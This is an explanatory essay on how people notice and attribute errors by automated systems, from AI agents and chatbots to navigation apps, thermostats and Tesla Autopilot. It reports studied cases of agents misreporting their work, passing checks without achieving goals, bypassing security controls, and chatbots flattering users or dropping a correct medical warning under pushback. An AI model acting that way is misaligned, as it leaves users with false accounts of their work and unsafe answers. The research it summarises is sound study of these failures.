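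Agents are harder to study this way, because much of their work happens between messages and the user may have only the agent's own report of it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. For example, one Reddit user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. This definition is narrower than that of an AI error, because it excludes problems the agent was unable to solve.

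The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. They read some of the posts themselves and used a language model to search for kinds of failure they had overlooked, which gave them 23 categories. A classifier then found 4,367 posts that described at least one of these failures. It was designed to avoid false positives. In a test against human labels, about 95% of the failures it identified were real, but it missed about a third of those present.

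The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but we can't tell from this how often agents fail. The other posts include product news, technical questions and success stories, and nobody knows how many tasks the 82,951 people had given to agents.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. They said whether they had experienced each kind of failure and rated, on five-point scales, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. This produced 365 sets of ratings, 14 to 17 for each category.

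### Severity, noticeability and experience

Participants expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between average severity and average noticeability was −0.61. A value of −1 would mean that ordering the categories from most to least serious also ordered them from hardest to easiest to notice, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. For example, bypassing a security control received one of the highest severity ratings (4.24 out of 5), and participants thought they could easily miss it.

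The correlation could arise because hidden failures continue for longer and so do more damage, or because people find a failure more alarming when they imagine not being able to see it. The survey measured only expectations, and participants didn't have to find failures in an agent's work. It can't show that agents' worst errors escape attention more often, but it is a good reason to test whether they do.

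People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice. Those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it rated its noticeability 0.48 points lower, after adjustment for differences between participants and categories. Those who thought it implausible rated it 0.34 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can only report failures they noticed at some point, so the experienced group can't include people whose agents failed without their knowledge. Suppose two users' agents both skip a file, and only one user finds out. That user will report the experience and may remember the mistake as easy to see, while the other will say it has never happened. Their ratings would then differ even if neither had learned anything.

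### Why posts and memories don't give a rate

Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each category. The clearest example is excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted, though 13 of the 16 people who rated it had encountered it.

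The Reddit posts were no better a guide to what participants had experienced.

| What the agent did | Share of the failures described on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounded more certain than was justified | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passed a check without achieving the goal | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
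| Agreed with the user despite the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattered or apologised too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Exposed information drew nearly twice as many Reddit posts as flattery, although far fewer survey participants had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, experience in the survey had practically no rank correlation with Reddit reports (0.03) or unprompted memories (−0.06).

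A leaked customer list makes a better story than an agent that calls every idea brilliant, so people are more likely to report it. Memory also depends on cues, so people asked in general terms to describe a failure recall only some of what happened. The Reddit communities were mostly technical, and a group of 73 people with different jobs may have had different problems.

Changes over time are also difficult to interpret. Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures, while the share that involved wasting time or resources, or stopping too early, rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents may have become better at following instructions and that users now give them larger tasks. But the shares always add up to 100%, so one can fall merely because people post more about another kind of failure.

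The scenarios helped participants remember errors, but the figures are not error rates. "13 of 16" means that 13 people reported encountering the problem at least once, and some might see it every day while others see it once a year. A vivid scenario could also lead someone to mistake a half-remembered annoyance for the problem described. And prompting cannot help people recall errors they never noticed.

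### Audits of consumer assistants

An audit avoids these problems because the testers choose the questions and check every answer, including those that an ordinary user would have accepted. They know how many answers they checked, so they can calculate

error rate = answers with an error ÷ answers checked

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. Results varied widely between assistants, and Gemini had significant problems in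 76% of its answers.

With 3,000 independent answers, chance alone would move a result of 45% by only about 2 percentage points in either direction. The choice of questions affects the result much more. Journalists asking about current events will find different errors from people asking for recipes or holiday plans. The assistants have also changed since 2025. The result also depends on what counts as an error. News organisations consider a missing or misleading source a serious fault, but a reader who only wanted to know who won an election may not count it as an error if the name is right.

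The audit doesn't show how many of these problems the public would notice. A reader might spot an outdated fact about their own country but miss an invented quotation from a politician abroad. To measure this, researchers could show the same answers to ordinary readers, without telling them that some are wrong, and see which ones they question or check. They would need to include many correct answers, since readers who see mostly faulty ones will soon become suspicious. For sourcing problems, they would also have to record whether readers open the links.

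### The missing figures for background functions

None of these methods is easy to apply to a function that runs in the background. Conversation records contain users' replies, but nobody replies to a spam filter. People rarely post about an invitation that never appeared in their feed, though they do post about an agent that deleted their files. An auditor can check an election result against the official count, but only the account's owner could say which of several hundred posts they wanted to see.

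Research on agents has a similar gap. Mittal and colleagues searched for influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of established research on their 23 kinds of failure. Only 20 of the 214 they found dealt with an agent acting for a user and evaluated it against that user's expectations.

Random sampling, as in Microsoft's Hotmail poll, comes closest to measuring how many errors go unnoticed. But Microsoft asked people to judge messages it showed them, so the poll couldn't measure how many misplaced messages they would have found on their own.

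To fill this gap, a developer could pick filtering decisions at random, wait a few weeks, and record whether the recipient had opened or rescued each message. Only then would it ask whether the filter had been wrong, because the question itself draws attention to the error. The result would be

share unnoticed = errors the user had not registered ÷ all errors in the sample

The sample would have to be large. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, 10,000 decisions yield about 100 errors, which is enough to estimate the share that went unnoticed to within roughly 10 percentage points if that share is near 50%. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the same precision requires 100,000 decisions, each with an answer from the person affected. Only the company running the filter has the records to draw such a sample.

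The method suits email because people can usually say whether they wanted a message. It would work less well for a feed, because a user who first sees a hidden post in June may not know whether they would have wanted to read it in March.

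## How people decide whether something was an error, and whose

A woman takes the same motorway to work every morning. One day, her navigation app directs her off it two exits early. She notices the unexpected detour, which could be an error or a sensible response to traffic. Whether she considers it an error depends on how she explains it.

### Five explanations for one detour

The table lists five possible explanations for a detour that surprises a driver, with invented frequencies for 100 such detours. It also shows the number of cases in which the motorway would look clear at the exit, assuming that it does in 20% of real jams, because the jam is further ahead, and in 80% of the other cases.

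| Explanation | What would suggest it | Detours | Detours with a clear road at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour: the app is avoiding a jam | A traffic report on the radio | 70 | 14 |
| Her own mistake: she told the app to avoid tolls and forgot | The app's settings | 10 | 8 |
| Another person: her husband added a stop | An extra stop on the route | 5 | 4 |
| The device or network: a weak signal misplaces the car | A position marker beside the motorway | 5 | 4 |
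| The AI function: it predicts a jam that doesn't exist | No sign of a jam in any other source | 10 | 8 |

Before she looks at the road, there is a 10% chance that the AI function is wrong. Seeing a clear road raises that to 21% (8 in 38), but a real jam further ahead is still the most likely explanation, at 37%.

Her knowledge of the app determines which explanations she considers. If she doesn't know that it uses live traffic data, she won't think of a jam, and the chance of an AI error will seem to be 8 in 24, or 33%. If she has also never heard of the toll setting, the chance will seem to be 50%. She may then complain about a detour that was working as intended, which Google's Guidebook would call a context error. Conversely, someone who is certain that the app never makes mistakes will explain away any evidence of one.

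Nobody does this arithmetic at the wheel, and if she takes the detour, she may never learn the answer.

### Missing posts on Facebook

People who don't know that a function exists have to explain its effects some other way. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. They asked whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's feed. Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook left any posts out.

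These 25 people thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or didn't visit often enough. The researchers then used a tool called FeedVis to show them everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had displayed. Eleven found they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed these friends didn't post, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share posts with them.

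How long people had used Facebook and how many friends they had there made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filtering. Those who knew had all tried to adjust their feed, and they visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they mentioned that Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. Twelve of the 15 who knew had noticed that some friends appeared much more often than others. Active use may have helped people discover the filter, but people who already suspected it existed also had more reason to look for its settings.

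Participants didn't consider every hidden post a mistake. When they saw ten displayed and ten hidden posts, chosen at random, they would have switched 17% of them on average. They were less happy with how often the feed showed each friend's posts, and they moved 43% of their friends to a different category. More than half came to appreciate the filtering during the study, although many had first reacted with surprise or anger.

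The 62.5% figure comes from a small sample in one area, and it is dated because feed ranking has since had more than a decade of publicity. People can also know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. A follow-up paper on these interviews, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, describes ten "folk theories" participants had about how the feed chose posts. Someone with a wrong theory might still blame a friend's silence on the wrong cause.

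### Self-blame with voice assistants and chatbots

Users of voice assistants know they are dealing with a machine, but they still sometimes blame themselves for its failures. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users, collected 199 failures from 107 users, and ran a survey. They found that people tended to blame themselves when their request had several reasonable meanings and the assistant accurately answered the wrong one.

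Suppose someone in Portland, Oregon, asks a voice assistant for the weather in Portland and hears the forecast for Portland, Maine. She may think she should have named the state, but this is an AI error because she could fairly expect the assistant to use her location. If she blames herself, she has no reason to report it.

People also sometimes blame the user when a chatbot goes wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online participants three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In the first, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong because it ignored the time zone. In the second, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. In the third, it invented a research article. About 12% of the written reactions to the wrong time blamed the user's input or behaviour,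 compared with 10% for the career advice and 4% for the invented article. The low figure for the article makes sense, because nothing in Alice's request could have caused the chatbot to invent a source. Participants might have judged themselves differently from how they judged Alice.

*Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, found that people blamed themselves less after following a wrong suggestion from a computer than after following one from a person. It found no significant difference in the other negative emotions it measured. This is compatible with the findings on voice assistants, since people may blame themselves for wording a request badly and still feel less responsible for following bad advice when it comes from a computer.

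Even when people don't blame the user, they disagree about who is responsible. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots were responsible for their actions, 39% of the explanations described them as just program code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues had 34 participants compare manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. Participants blamed the company and its developers, the model, or the user, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear.

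The study is about manipulation, which isn't the same as error, but it also illustrates how people explain away odd behaviour. Participants often missed flattery and wordiness or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Accepting them as normal corresponds to "intended behaviour" in the detour table.

### What makes an error seem serious

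*Off the Mark*, a Marketing Science Institute working paper by Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022), compares technical and social errors by assistants in four online experiments. An assistant makes a technical error when it fails to do what someone asked, and a social error when it does what they asked in a way that offends people.

In the first two experiments, 268 and 339 US participants imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. Each participant read one of five scenarios, four with an error and one without. In the minor technical error, the assistant asked for the command three times before saying it couldn't help, and in the severe one it didn't respond at all. The minor social error was an offensive joke about blondes, and the severe one was a racist joke. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would use the assistant again.

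| Error | Average intention to use it again, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor technical | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Severe technical | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Minor social | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Severe social | 3.46 | 2.35 |

Severity made a large difference for social errors but almost none for technical ones. In both experiments, people rated the assistant that told the blonde joke about as likeable and competent as the one that made no error. The first experiment had only about 50 people per scenario, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

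Mueller and colleagues argue that people expect machines to be competent but socially clumsy, so a minor social error does little to lower their opinion of the machine. A simpler explanation is that the family still got a joke when the machine told the blonde joke, but got none after either technical error. That would also explain why the severity of the technical error hardly mattered.

The third experiment, with 301 participants, has the same problem. An assistant that ignored a request for music scored 2.9 out of 7 for competence, while one that played a song with explicit lyrics scored 4.3. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a technical error in which the assistant still responds, such as telling a joke without the punchline.

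Baughan and colleagues found that it also matters whether the failure gets in the way. Users readily forgave an assistant that activated by mistake, because this didn't stop them from doing anything. They lost more trust when it kept listening after they had finished speaking, which they felt wasted their time. They would presumably be less forgiving if a mistaken activation sent a private conversation to a colleague, as happened to the couple in Portland.

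People can also disagree about whether an output is an error. In the chatbot study, participants called the career advice a minor error in 40% of the written reactions and a major one in 19%. One participant thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism" in the reply.

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they would be angry and would stop using the chatbot. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.7 for the invented article, 3.4 for the wrong time and 3.3 for the career advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. But participants were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after either of the other errors. The study used only one example of each kind of error, so we can't tell whether people generally take bias less seriously than a wrong fact or just didn't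 mind this piece of career advice very much.

### Correct driving with a wrong explanation

A mistake in one part of a product can make people doubt a part that works. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested this with 232 people, many of them young (the average age was 23.6), who watched simulated videos of a self-driving car. Each participant saw nine traffic situations in three versions. The car drove identically and correctly in all three, but its explanation changed:

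- An accurate explanation gave the right action and the right reason, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, for example by calling the pedestrian a cyclist.
- In the third version both were wrong, so the car claimed to be merging right for a cyclist while it was actually slowing down for a pedestrian.

| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
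|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Share preferring the car to taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

Wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving even though the driving was the same. Confidence fell by about another half point if the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident. The researchers removed three of the 27 situations from the analysis because the car drove imperfectly in them.

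The participants may have had a good reason to be less confident, although Kaufman and colleagues call this effect surprising. If a car's explanation labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car might also have misidentified the pedestrian when it braked. The participants couldn't tell whether the same software produced both the explanation and the driving. Their doubts would be mistaken only if the explanation were unconnected to how the car makes decisions.

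The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants saw each situation three times with different explanations and could easily work out what the study was about. They also watched videos instead of driving, so their preference for taking control doesn't show what they would do on a real road.

### When users override correct output

Suppose the commuter has ruled out everything except a real jam and a false prediction of one. From the table, the chance of a false prediction is then 8 in 22, or 36%. If ignoring a wrong detour saves her 8 minutes and ignoring a right one costs her 20, she should stay on the motorway only if

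chance of an error × 8 > chance of a real jam × 20

With a 36% chance of an error, the left side is about 3 minutes and the right side about 13, so she should take the detour even though there is a fair chance it is wrong. She should ignore it only if the chance of an error is above 71%.

A driver who ignores a correct detour at least finds out when she reaches the jam. Other overrides give less feedback and can do more damage. Someone who finds a convincing phishing email in the spam folder may decide that the filter made a mistake, mark the message "Not spam" and give a criminal their password. If the filter learns from such corrections, marking the message also trains it to treat similar ones as wanted.

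A chatbot may apologise for an error it did not make, so its apology is poor evidence that the original answer was wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues note that current chatbots tend to accept blame for anything the user dislikes, without pushing back. Suppose a chatbot correctly warns a user not to take a medicine with alcohol, and the user wrongly insists that it is safe. If the chatbot apologises and withdraws the warning, the user has replaced a correct answer with a dangerous one.

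Baughan and colleagues cite a study in which a voice assistant's attempts to correct itself greatly improved people's opinion of it after a real mistake, but could have the opposite effect when nothing needed correcting.

People may rarely reject correct output. The false-alarm rate in the object recognition study was about 4%, though even a low rate matters when most outputs are correct.

### Whether explanations inform or persuade

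An explanation improves people's judgement only if it helps them tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If it makes them accept more of both, it is only persuasive. d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, distinguishes the two cases. In this invented example, a user sees the same outputs with no explanation, a persuasive one and an informative one.

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ |
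|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Persuasive explanation | 98% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 30% | 2.2 |

Both explanations increase the acceptance of correct outputs, so a company that measured only satisfaction with correct answers might prefer the persuasive one.

Mueller and colleagues' fourth experiment looks more like persuasion. They asked 337 participants to imagine a voice assistant choosing gifts for a friend. In the social-error scenario, the items it put in the shopping cart were a T-shirt with a slogan about hitting a woman, socks with marijuana leaves and a nude calendar. In the technical-error scenario, it failed to suggest anything. For some participants, the assistant explained that it used their search history and customer ratings.

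Participants who did not get the explanation were less willing to use the assistant again after the social error than after the technical one, by 0.91 points out of 7 for errors of average severity, but there was no significant difference among those who did get it. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the explanation improved the assistant's ratings after social errors but made it seem less useful, and people less willing to use it, after technical errors. They suggest that the explanation may have raised expectations that the assistant failed to meet.

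But the explanation didn't make the T-shirt a better gift. It may have helped people understand where the suggestions came from, or it may have shifted some of the blame to their own search history. We can't tell which from the ratings.

The car study provides some contrary evidence. People with basic driving knowledge could compare the explanations with what they saw on the road, and their satisfaction dropped sharply when an explanation was wrong. They didn't accept explanations just because the car provided them. Kaufman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI in some cases and increased it in others.

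In the apology study, participants saw pairs of apologies that the researchers had written and chose the one they preferred. There were three kinds of apology: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. Participants preferred the explanation overall and after the wrong reservation time. They preferred empathy after the career advice, partly because the explanation attributed the error to biased training data, which some people took as an excuse. They had no significant preference after the invented article.

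People said they appreciated an explanation in about half of the reasons they gave for choosing the explanatory apology, but they mentioned learning something that would improve future interactions in only 7%. The chatbot corrected its mistake in every version, so participants never had to use an explanation to decide whether an answer was right.

A more direct test would mix correct and wrong outputs, give only some participants an explanation, and measure how many outputs of each kind each group accepted. Explanations would probably help most when they mention something the user can check. A commuter can check "accident at junction 12" against radio traffic reports, but "fastest route based on current conditions" would sound just as plausible if the app had wrongly detected a jam.

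## Automation surprise in cars, homes and AI agents

An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, such as when a navigation app sends a commuter off the motorway two exits early. The idea comes from research on airline cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the flying and even experienced pilots sometimes couldn't tell what the aircraft was doing.

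### The questions pilots asked

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that pilots asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In an experiment for NASA, Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1993) examined pilots' mental models of the flight management system. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and when it fails. In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings published a paper on automation surprises.

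Woods and Sarter (1998) report more questions from pilots in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, including how they had got into a mode and how to stop the machine from doing something. One complaint was that changes could creep in unless you stared at the display. Woods and Sarter also count it as a surprise when the system fails to act, for example when an aircraft flies past the point where the pilots expected it to start descending.

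They found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user's mental model has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews generally discovered these misunderstandings when the aircraft did something unexpected, rather than from their displays. This sometimes left too little time to recover. Most of the misunderstandings had no significant consequences, but a few contributed to accidents.

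### Mode errors and surprises without a malfunction

A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it responds to an input. With Caps Lock on, for example, the same key produces a capital letter. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would suit one mode but is taken when the device is in another. The chapter attributes such errors to the user and the device together, because the user has lost track of the mode and the device treats the same input differently in each one.

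Some systems also change modes without a command, because of a sensor reading or their internal logic. The user then has to keep track of changes they didn't make. Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that flexible systems have a drawback, since people must know more about how each mode works and pay attention to which one is active.

An automated system can surprise people even when it is working correctly, as when the commuter's app sends her on a detour to avoid a real jam. If a spam filter mistakenly hides a job offer, the error surprises nobody until the applicant finds out.

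### A thermostat and its user as two state machines

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, presents a method for finding possible surprises in a design. An analyst describes the system as a *state machine*, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. The analyst then describes a plausible mental model in the same way and runs both on the same inputs:

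machine's next state = f(machine's current state, input)

user's next expected state = g(user's current expected state, input)

The analyst looks for any sequence of inputs after which the two disagree about something that matters to the user.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also used formal models to study such mismatches. Rushby cites their example of an autopilot that made it impossible for pilots to accurately predict what certain actions would do. More training won't solve that problem if the display looks the same in two states where the autopilot responds differently to the same action.

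A hypothetical thermostat has three modes. *Schedule* keeps the house at 20°C until 22:00 and at 16°C overnight. *Hold* keeps the temperature the user sets by hand. *Away* lowers the temperature to 15°C when the thermostat detects that everyone has left.

A father with a sick child wants the house to stay warm all night, so he sets a hold at 20°C. He knows about Away mode but assumes his hold will resume when he gets home. The thermostat instead returns to Schedule.

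| Time | Input | Thermostat's mode and target | What the father expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | He sets a hold at 20°C | Hold, 20°C | Hold, 20°C |
| 19:00 | Everyone goes out to buy medicine | Away, 15°C | Away, 15°C |
| 19:40 | They return | Schedule, 20°C | Hold, 20°C |
| 22:00 | The night schedule begins | Schedule, 16°C | Hold, 20°C |
| 02:00 | None, but he wakes up cold | Schedule, 16°C | Hold, 20°C |

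The modes diverge at 19:40, but the target temperatures don't diverge until 22:00, and he notices only at 02:00. Between 19:40 and 22:00, the target temperature would look right to him, so he could discover the problem only if the thermostat showed its mode and he looked.

A computer can find this sequence without knowing about the child or the medicine. Suppose the thermostat has four inputs (set a hold, cancel it, leave and return) and ignores any that make no sense in its current state, such as returning when someone is already home. Starting from Schedule, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of three inputs, and only one ends with different modes: set a hold, leave, return.

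As sequences get longer, there are soon too many to list, but the computer doesn't need to. It records each combination of machine state and expected state that it reaches, so it doesn't have to explore any of them twice. Because the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends.

The designer could make the thermostat resume the hold, or have it announce "Hold cancelled, back to schedule" when someone returns. Resuming the hold would help this father but might surprise a family that sets a hold before a two-week holiday and expects the normal schedule afterwards. The designer would need to check the thermostat against both households' mental models, because they differ.

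### An autopilot that climbed too high

Rushby demonstrates the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function that would level the aircraft off there.

Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly. This change disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of that mode. With the limit disarmed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

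The only sign that the limit was no longer armed was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. The captain could hardly have read and understood that change in a tenth of a second.

Rushby assumed a mental model in which an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. His software found the conflicting sequence in 0.24 seconds. He then tested a repair based on an earlier manual analysis by Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer. The repair removed the original conflict but introduced another, because switching to a mode that holds the current altitude now cancelled the limit. Fixing that exposed a third conflict. After one more change, the software found no differences between the mental model and the machine.

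Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the limit is armed. A status light prevented the pilot's actions from causing surprises, provided the pilot checked it before each action. Real crews may not check it that often, since Woods and Sarter found that they usually noticed a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays.

The method therefore finds conflicts between a design and an assumed mental model, but it can't show how many people have that model or how often they run into the conflict. Rushby acknowledges that it also ignores problems such as failing to recall the right mental model or having too much to attend to. He didn't know whether his simplified description matched the real autopilot.

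### When drivers cancel the steering without realising

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise both. In the cars that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated, turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on.

A driver who thinks Autopilot is one function, either on or off, has a mental model that doesn't include this combination. If they turn the wheel slightly too hard and then relax their grip, they may expect the car to keep steering, but it only maintains its speed.

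NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA excluded 377 from its main categories because, for example, another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was inconclusive. In 111 of the remaining 579 crashes (19%), the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer inadvertently or unknowingly while cruise control stayed on.

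NHTSA examined 55 of these 111 crashes in more detail. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. These drivers had seconds, while the father with the thermostat took more than six hours to notice the divergence.

NHTSA relied mainly on video, vehicle data and Tesla's accounts, which can't establish what each driver believed. It attributed these crashes mainly to driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design. The 19% is also a share of crashes, so it doesn't measure how often drivers cancel Autosteer by accident. Many who do presumably notice and correct the steering without crashing.

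Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, so drivers don't have to remember to switch it back on. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing than other drivers to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. They may have learned to leave the wheel alone to avoid an unwanted mode change.

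Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls. NHTSA concluded that there had been a critical safety gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

### Disengagement with little or no warning

Some systems have switched themselves off without warning the driver. In IIHS's tests, Volvo's Pilot Assist did this when the driver unbuckled the seat belt. According to Autobody News, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings cover several kinds of safeguard, so a poor rating doesn't mean that a system switches off without warning.

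Even an obvious change of control can come too late for the driver to react. Fortune (2022) reports that in 16 crashes NHTSA was investigating, Autopilot stopped controlling the car an average of less than a second before impact. Most of the cars issued a collision alert just before the crash. A driver who was looking elsewhere might have noticed the handover with surprise, but would have had almost no time to act on it.

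This doesn't show that the handovers caused the crashes. NHTSA investigators were later able to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so a driver watching the road would often have noticed it well before Autopilot gave up control.

### Unexpected braking

"Phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slows down on what appears to be a clear road, is much easier to notice. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an investigation of about 695,000 model year 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

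NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla reported 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many. Neither figure is an error rate. Complaints to NHTSA also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage. Publicity probably prompted some owners to report braking they had already experienced.

Reported incidents then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June. Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, which may explain much of the decline. Some drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped bothering to complain. A driver who expects the car to brake at a certain shadow is no longer surprised when it does, even if the braking is still an error.

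NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the case, but said that closing it didn't mean there was no safety defect.

### Errors that surprised drivers too late

Automation can also make a serious error without doing anything that feels unusual. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. Three people died. The cars recorded no braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact.

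In one of the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that the driver was distracted by the infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation. The other driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone. Both cars were in hands-free mode. A driver could confuse this with BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, but the NTSB didn't attribute either crash to that confusion.

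In each case, a car ahead had just swerved to avoid the stationary vehicles, so someone watching the road could have seen the danger. But an inattentive driver has no sudden movement to notice when their own car continues smoothly in its lane.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns failures that are harder for a driver to recognise. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires supervision, uses cameras that can lose visibility in conditions such as glare. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect that conditions were impairing the cameras or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

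Drivers can see glare but not how much of the road it hides from the cameras. Because the screen shows no warning, they may assume the car still detects the vehicle ahead. Tesla estimated that a later update to the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage of its process.

### Updates and systems that learn

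A product update can make a user's correct mental model wrong through no mistake of their own. If the father's thermostat used to resume his hold after an outing, he had good reason to expect it to do so that night, even if an update had changed that rule.

Rushby suggests checking a mental model of one aircraft, such as an Airbus A320, against the design of another, such as an A340. The differences could show what pilots need to learn when they change aircraft. Developers could check updates the same way, by comparing the new version with a mental model based on the old one. They could change the new version or warn users about the specific difference, instead of announcing only "improvements and bug fixes".

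Learning makes this harder because behaviour can change without an update. A thermostat that adjusts its schedule to a family's habits may have different rules in January than it had in October. The analyst could include every possible schedule in the state machine, but the search would then find many conflicts that this family will never experience, and someone would have to decide which ones matter.

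Changes to sensors or software can also alter behaviour without being documented as a new mode. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on phantom braking aligned with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. A driver can't tell from the name "Autopilot" whether the car uses radar.

### Whether the method works for AI agents

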